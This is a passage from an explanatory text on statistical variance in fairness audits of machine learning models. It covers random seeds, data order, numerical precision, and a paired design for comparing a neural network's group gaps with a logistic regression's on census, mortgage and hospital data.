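If each retraining of the network also uses a new seed, the last experiment mixes the effects of the training sample and the seed. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 2.5 points when both change and 2 points when only the seed changes. The training sample then accounts for a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2.5^2 - 2^2} = 1.5$ points.

### Data order and the least represented group

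Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated why the random seed affects measured gaps. They trained a small network 50 times on one fixed split of census income data and tracked the gap between men and women from the 100th to the 300th pass through the data. They measured this gap as the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates.

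Gaps rose and fell almost together in runs with the same data order but different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 in runs with the same starting weights but different data orders. Overall performance varied much less than the gap. High-earning women, the smallest of the four groups by sex and income, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their prediction change during this period.

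The data a network saw most recently in training had the greatest influence on its gap. When the researchers trained 1,000 saved networks from different runs a little further on the same sequence of data, their gaps moved close together. The researchers could also deliberately widen or narrow the gap with a single pass through the data in a chosen order, with little loss of overall accuracy. A developer who can choose the seed or the stopping point therefore has some control over the gap.

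This supports the objection that much of the spread comes from data order, and that the spread is therefore not evidence that networks settle on fundamentally different solutions. If so, averaging a network's predictions over several late training passes might reduce the spread. But an organisation that deploys a single saved network still gets that version's gap.

Ganesh and colleagues also summarise earlier studies. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds and found that fairness varied significantly between them. Amir and colleagues retested bias-reduction methods on clinical text and found no statistically significant improvement after allowing for differences between runs. Friedler and colleagues found that changing how the data are split also had a notable effect, a source of variation that applies to logistic regression too.

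Three seeds are too few to measure well how much a gap varies between runs. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average selection-rate gap of 0.40 over three seeds for an unmitigated network on the Adult income data. Runs of 0.43, 0.37 and 0.39, for example, would give that average after rounding. Their standard deviation would be 0.03, but the 95% interval for the average would run from 0.32 to 0.47. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate.

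### Numerical execution contracts

The same trained model can also give slightly different scores on different computers, because chips and software round numbers differently. *Same Model, Different People* uses the term "numerical execution contract" for the full set of choices that affect this rounding: the precision of the inputs and of each multiplication, the order in which the computer adds the results, and the format of the output.

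If a contract changes a person's score $s$ by $\delta$, the decision can change only if the score was already close enough to the cutoff $t$:

$$|s - t| \le |\delta|$$

The researchers kept the trained models, test records, cutoffs and audit code fixed. They compared results under different numerical settings with a reference computed to about 16 significant digits. One set of settings changed only the arithmetic, for example by rounding numbers to about three digits before multiplying them. Another set used low-precision formats that reduce the computing resources needed to run a model. These formats can also round the model's stored weights.

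For each task, a logistic regression and an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units used the same inputs. The census tasks were to predict income (39,133 test records) and employment (75,763 test records) in California. The mortgage task was to predict which of 69,370 applications lenders approved. The census models received race and sex as inputs, but the mortgage models didn't.

The table gives the gaps under the reference arithmetic in percentage points, with 95% intervals from bootstraps of the test records. With more than two groups, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. The error gap is again the larger of the true positive and false positive rate gaps. A gap of 5 points or less passes under the study's own tolerance, which is not a legal standard.

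| Task and groups | Selection-rate gap: logistic regression | Selection-rate gap: MLP | Error gap: logistic regression | Error gap: MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, race | 37.1 (35.5–38.6), fail | 32.0 (30.4–33.6), fail | 35.8 (32.2–39.3), fail | 28.5 (25.4–32.3), fail |
| Income, sex | 13.8 (12.8–14.7), fail | 13.6 (12.6–14.5), fail | 8.8 (7.5–10.2), fail | 8.2 (6.8–9.5), fail |
| Employment, race | 16.7 (15.4–18.7), fail | 14.8 (13.3–16.6), fail | 13.9 (12.0–15.8), fail | 9.1 (7.5–11.1), fail |
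| Employment, sex | 8.8 (8.1–9.5), fail | 3.9 (3.2–4.6), pass | 11.5 (10.8–12.3), fail | 6.2 (5.6–7.0), fail |
| Mortgage, race | 9.4 (7.7–13.5), fail | 6.1 (4.8–11.7), fail | 14.3 (8.4–34.5), fail | 14.7 (6.3–31.2), fail |
| Mortgage, ethnicity | 4.7 (3.6–5.8), pass | 3.2 (2.2–4.3), pass | 5.3 (2.8–11.8), fail | 1.3 (1.0–8.0), pass |
| Mortgage, sex | 3.3 (2.8–3.9), pass | 1.7 (1.3–2.4), pass | 7.4 (4.3–10.6), fail | 3.8 (1.4–7.2), pass |

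The MLP had the smaller gap in 13 of the 14 comparisons and passed three tests that the logistic regression failed. The two models' intervals are clearly separate in five comparisons, including both comparisons for employment by sex. Two of the MLP's three extra passes are much less certain because their intervals extend above 5 points.

The remaining pass, on the gap in selection rates between men and women in employment, depends on whether the auditor weights the records. When the researchers weighted them to represent California's population, the MLP's gap rose from 3.9 to 5.4 points, and it failed this test too.

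Some intervals are lopsided, such as 1.0 to 8.0 around an estimate of 1.3. The gap is measured between whichever groups are highest and lowest in each bootstrap sample, so chance differences tend to widen it. An auditor who chooses the two groups in advance avoids this problem.

### Rounding, low precision and a new seed

Changing only the arithmetic had almost no effect. None of the logistic regression's decisions changed, partly because the faster, less precise arithmetic on these chips doesn't apply to a model with a single output and no hidden layers. At most 31 of the MLP's decisions changed on any task, and every pass or fail result stayed the same.

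Low-precision formats had larger effects on both models, changing up to 1,601 of the logistic regression's employment decisions and 860 of the MLP's. On the census and mortgage tasks, only two pass-or-fail results changed, both for the logistic regression's gaps between ethnic groups in the mortgage data. Those gaps started at 4.7 and 5.3 points, so a small change was enough to move them across the 5-point threshold. Both results also involved a "joint" category for couples of different ethnicities, and the changes disappeared when the researchers excluded it.

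The researchers also retrained the MLP once with a new seed. The comparison below includes a fourth task, predicting whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| What changed | MLP decisions changed per task | Largest change in a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic only | 0 to 31 | 0.2 points |
| Low-precision format | 8 to 860 | 3.9 points |
| New seed | 1,587 to 2,594 | 5.9 points |

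Retraining with the new seed changed 3.4% to 8.0% of decisions, depending on the task, but no pass or fail results. No gap moved by more than 1.1 times the width of its bootstrap interval. In the five comparisons where the two models' intervals don't overlap, the difference between the models is larger than that, so retraining with this seed can't explain those differences. A single retraining doesn't show how far other seeds would move the gaps.

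Small test groups can exaggerate the effect of changing the random seed. In the hospital data, one comparison by race included a group with only 31 readmissions, so changing the predictions for two of them in the same direction would move the group's true positive rate by 6.5 percentage points.

Low precision can also change an audit's result by shifting everyone's scores. The researchers ran a language model with 24 billion parameters on the employment task in an 8-bit format. It selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its selection-rate gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so it passed the audit instead of failing. When they adjusted the cutoff to bring the selection rate back to 45%, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again.

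A company could exploit this by choosing whichever format passes. The researchers therefore recommend that the auditor list the acceptable contracts before scoring anyone and report the range of results across them.

### A baseline borrowed from another paper

Pannekoek and Spigler (2021), in *Investigating Trade-offs in Utility, Fairness and Differential Privacy in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on the Adult data with ten seeds. Their main interest was privacy, but they also compared the ordinary network with a logistic regression. The network's selection-rate gap between men and women averaged 0.131, with a standard deviation of 0.0147. They concluded that this was significantly smaller than the logistic regression's gap of 0.158, which they took from Xu, Yuan and Wu (2019), *Achieving Differential Privacy and Fairness in Logistic Regression*.

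The standard deviation in their text for the logistic regression, 0.00064, is a misprint. The original paper gives 0.0064, as does Pannekoek and Spigler's own table. Their reported $t$ statistic of −5.3 also matches the larger value:

$$t = \frac{0.1310 - 0.1577}{\sqrt{(0.0147^2 + 0.0064^2)/10}} = -5.3$$

With 0.00064 it would be −5.7. The misprint doesn't affect the conclusion, but the comparison has a more serious problem.

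The two standard deviations may measure different things. Xu and colleagues ran their models ten times but don't say what changed between runs. An ordinary logistic regression, fully trained on the same data, would give the same gap every time, so they may have changed the split. Pannekoek and Spigler changed the seed and used Adult's standard test set of about 15,000 people for every run. A test set of that size has a sampling error of roughly 0.006, which affects all ten networks alike, so their standard deviation doesn't include it. Adding it reduces the difference between the two models from 5.3 standard errors to about 3.4.

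The difference is still large, but it could come from the data split, the inputs or the training procedure rather than the kind of model. For example, Xu and colleagues' logistic regression doesn't use sex as an input, so a fair comparison would have to leave sex out of the network's inputs too.

Gaps on the Adult data can differ far more than this between papers. Parikh and colleagues report a gap of 0.40, three times Pannekoek and Spigler's, although both come from ordinary networks. Parikh and colleagues chose their cutoffs on validation data and, in some tests, changed the share of positive outcomes in each group, which could explain much of the difference. Papers can also repeat figures from earlier work. *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness in machine learning* (2023), for example, lists models from both privacy papers beside its own.

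### A minimum design for comparing two models

An auditor who wants to know whether a network has a different gap from a logistic regression can train both and compare them on the same people:

1. Split the data once, keeping each person's or household's records together, and use the same split for both models.
2. Give both models the same inputs. Tune each on validation data, and choose the groups, the gap and the rule for setting cutoffs before looking at the test data.
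3. Train the logistic regression to completion and the network from about 20 seeds. Keep every run.
4. Subtract the logistic regression's gap from each network's gap, keeping the signs, and average the differences.
5. Bootstrap the test people. In each sample, recompute the gaps for the logistic regression and all the networks, and average the differences again.

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences over $K$ seeds and $b$ is the standard deviation of the average difference over the bootstrap samples, the standard error is approximately

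$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{K} + b^2}$$

Suppose the college's test set contains 1,000 failing students from each group. The logistic regression misses 40% in group A and 50% in group B, a gap of 10 points. Over 20 seeds, the network's average gap is 7 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The network's gap is therefore 3 points smaller on average, and variation between seeds gives this difference a standard error of $2/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.45 points.

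The sampling error of the difference depends on whether the auditor pairs the predictions. If the college tested the models on separate groups of students, the sampling error would be about 3.1 points and the 95% interval would run from −9.2 to 3.2, so the college couldn't tell which model had the smaller gap. If it tests both on the same students, and each network disagrees with the logistic regression on about 10% of them, the sampling error is at most 1.4 points. The interval then runs from −5.9 to −0.1, which is modest evidence that the network has the smaller gap.

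This interval applies to models trained on one set of records. To check whether the result depends on those records, the college can repeat the comparison on bootstrap samples of the training data, keeping the test students the same. If some students appear more than once in the test data, the college should bootstrap students instead of records. In the hospital data from *Same Model, Different People*, resampling patients instead of hospital stays made the intervals up to 1.7 times as wide.

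If retraining 20 times takes too much computing time, saved versions from late in a single run can give a rough idea of the seed's effect. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gaps over passes 100 to 300 of one run had almost the same distribution as the gaps from 200 separate runs. They tested this on small networks whose accuracy had already levelled off, so it may not hold for a network that is still improving.

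Retraining the model with unlimited seeds instead of 20 would narrow the college's interval only from 2.9 points on either side to 2.8. To halve the interval, the college would need about four times as many failing students in the test set.
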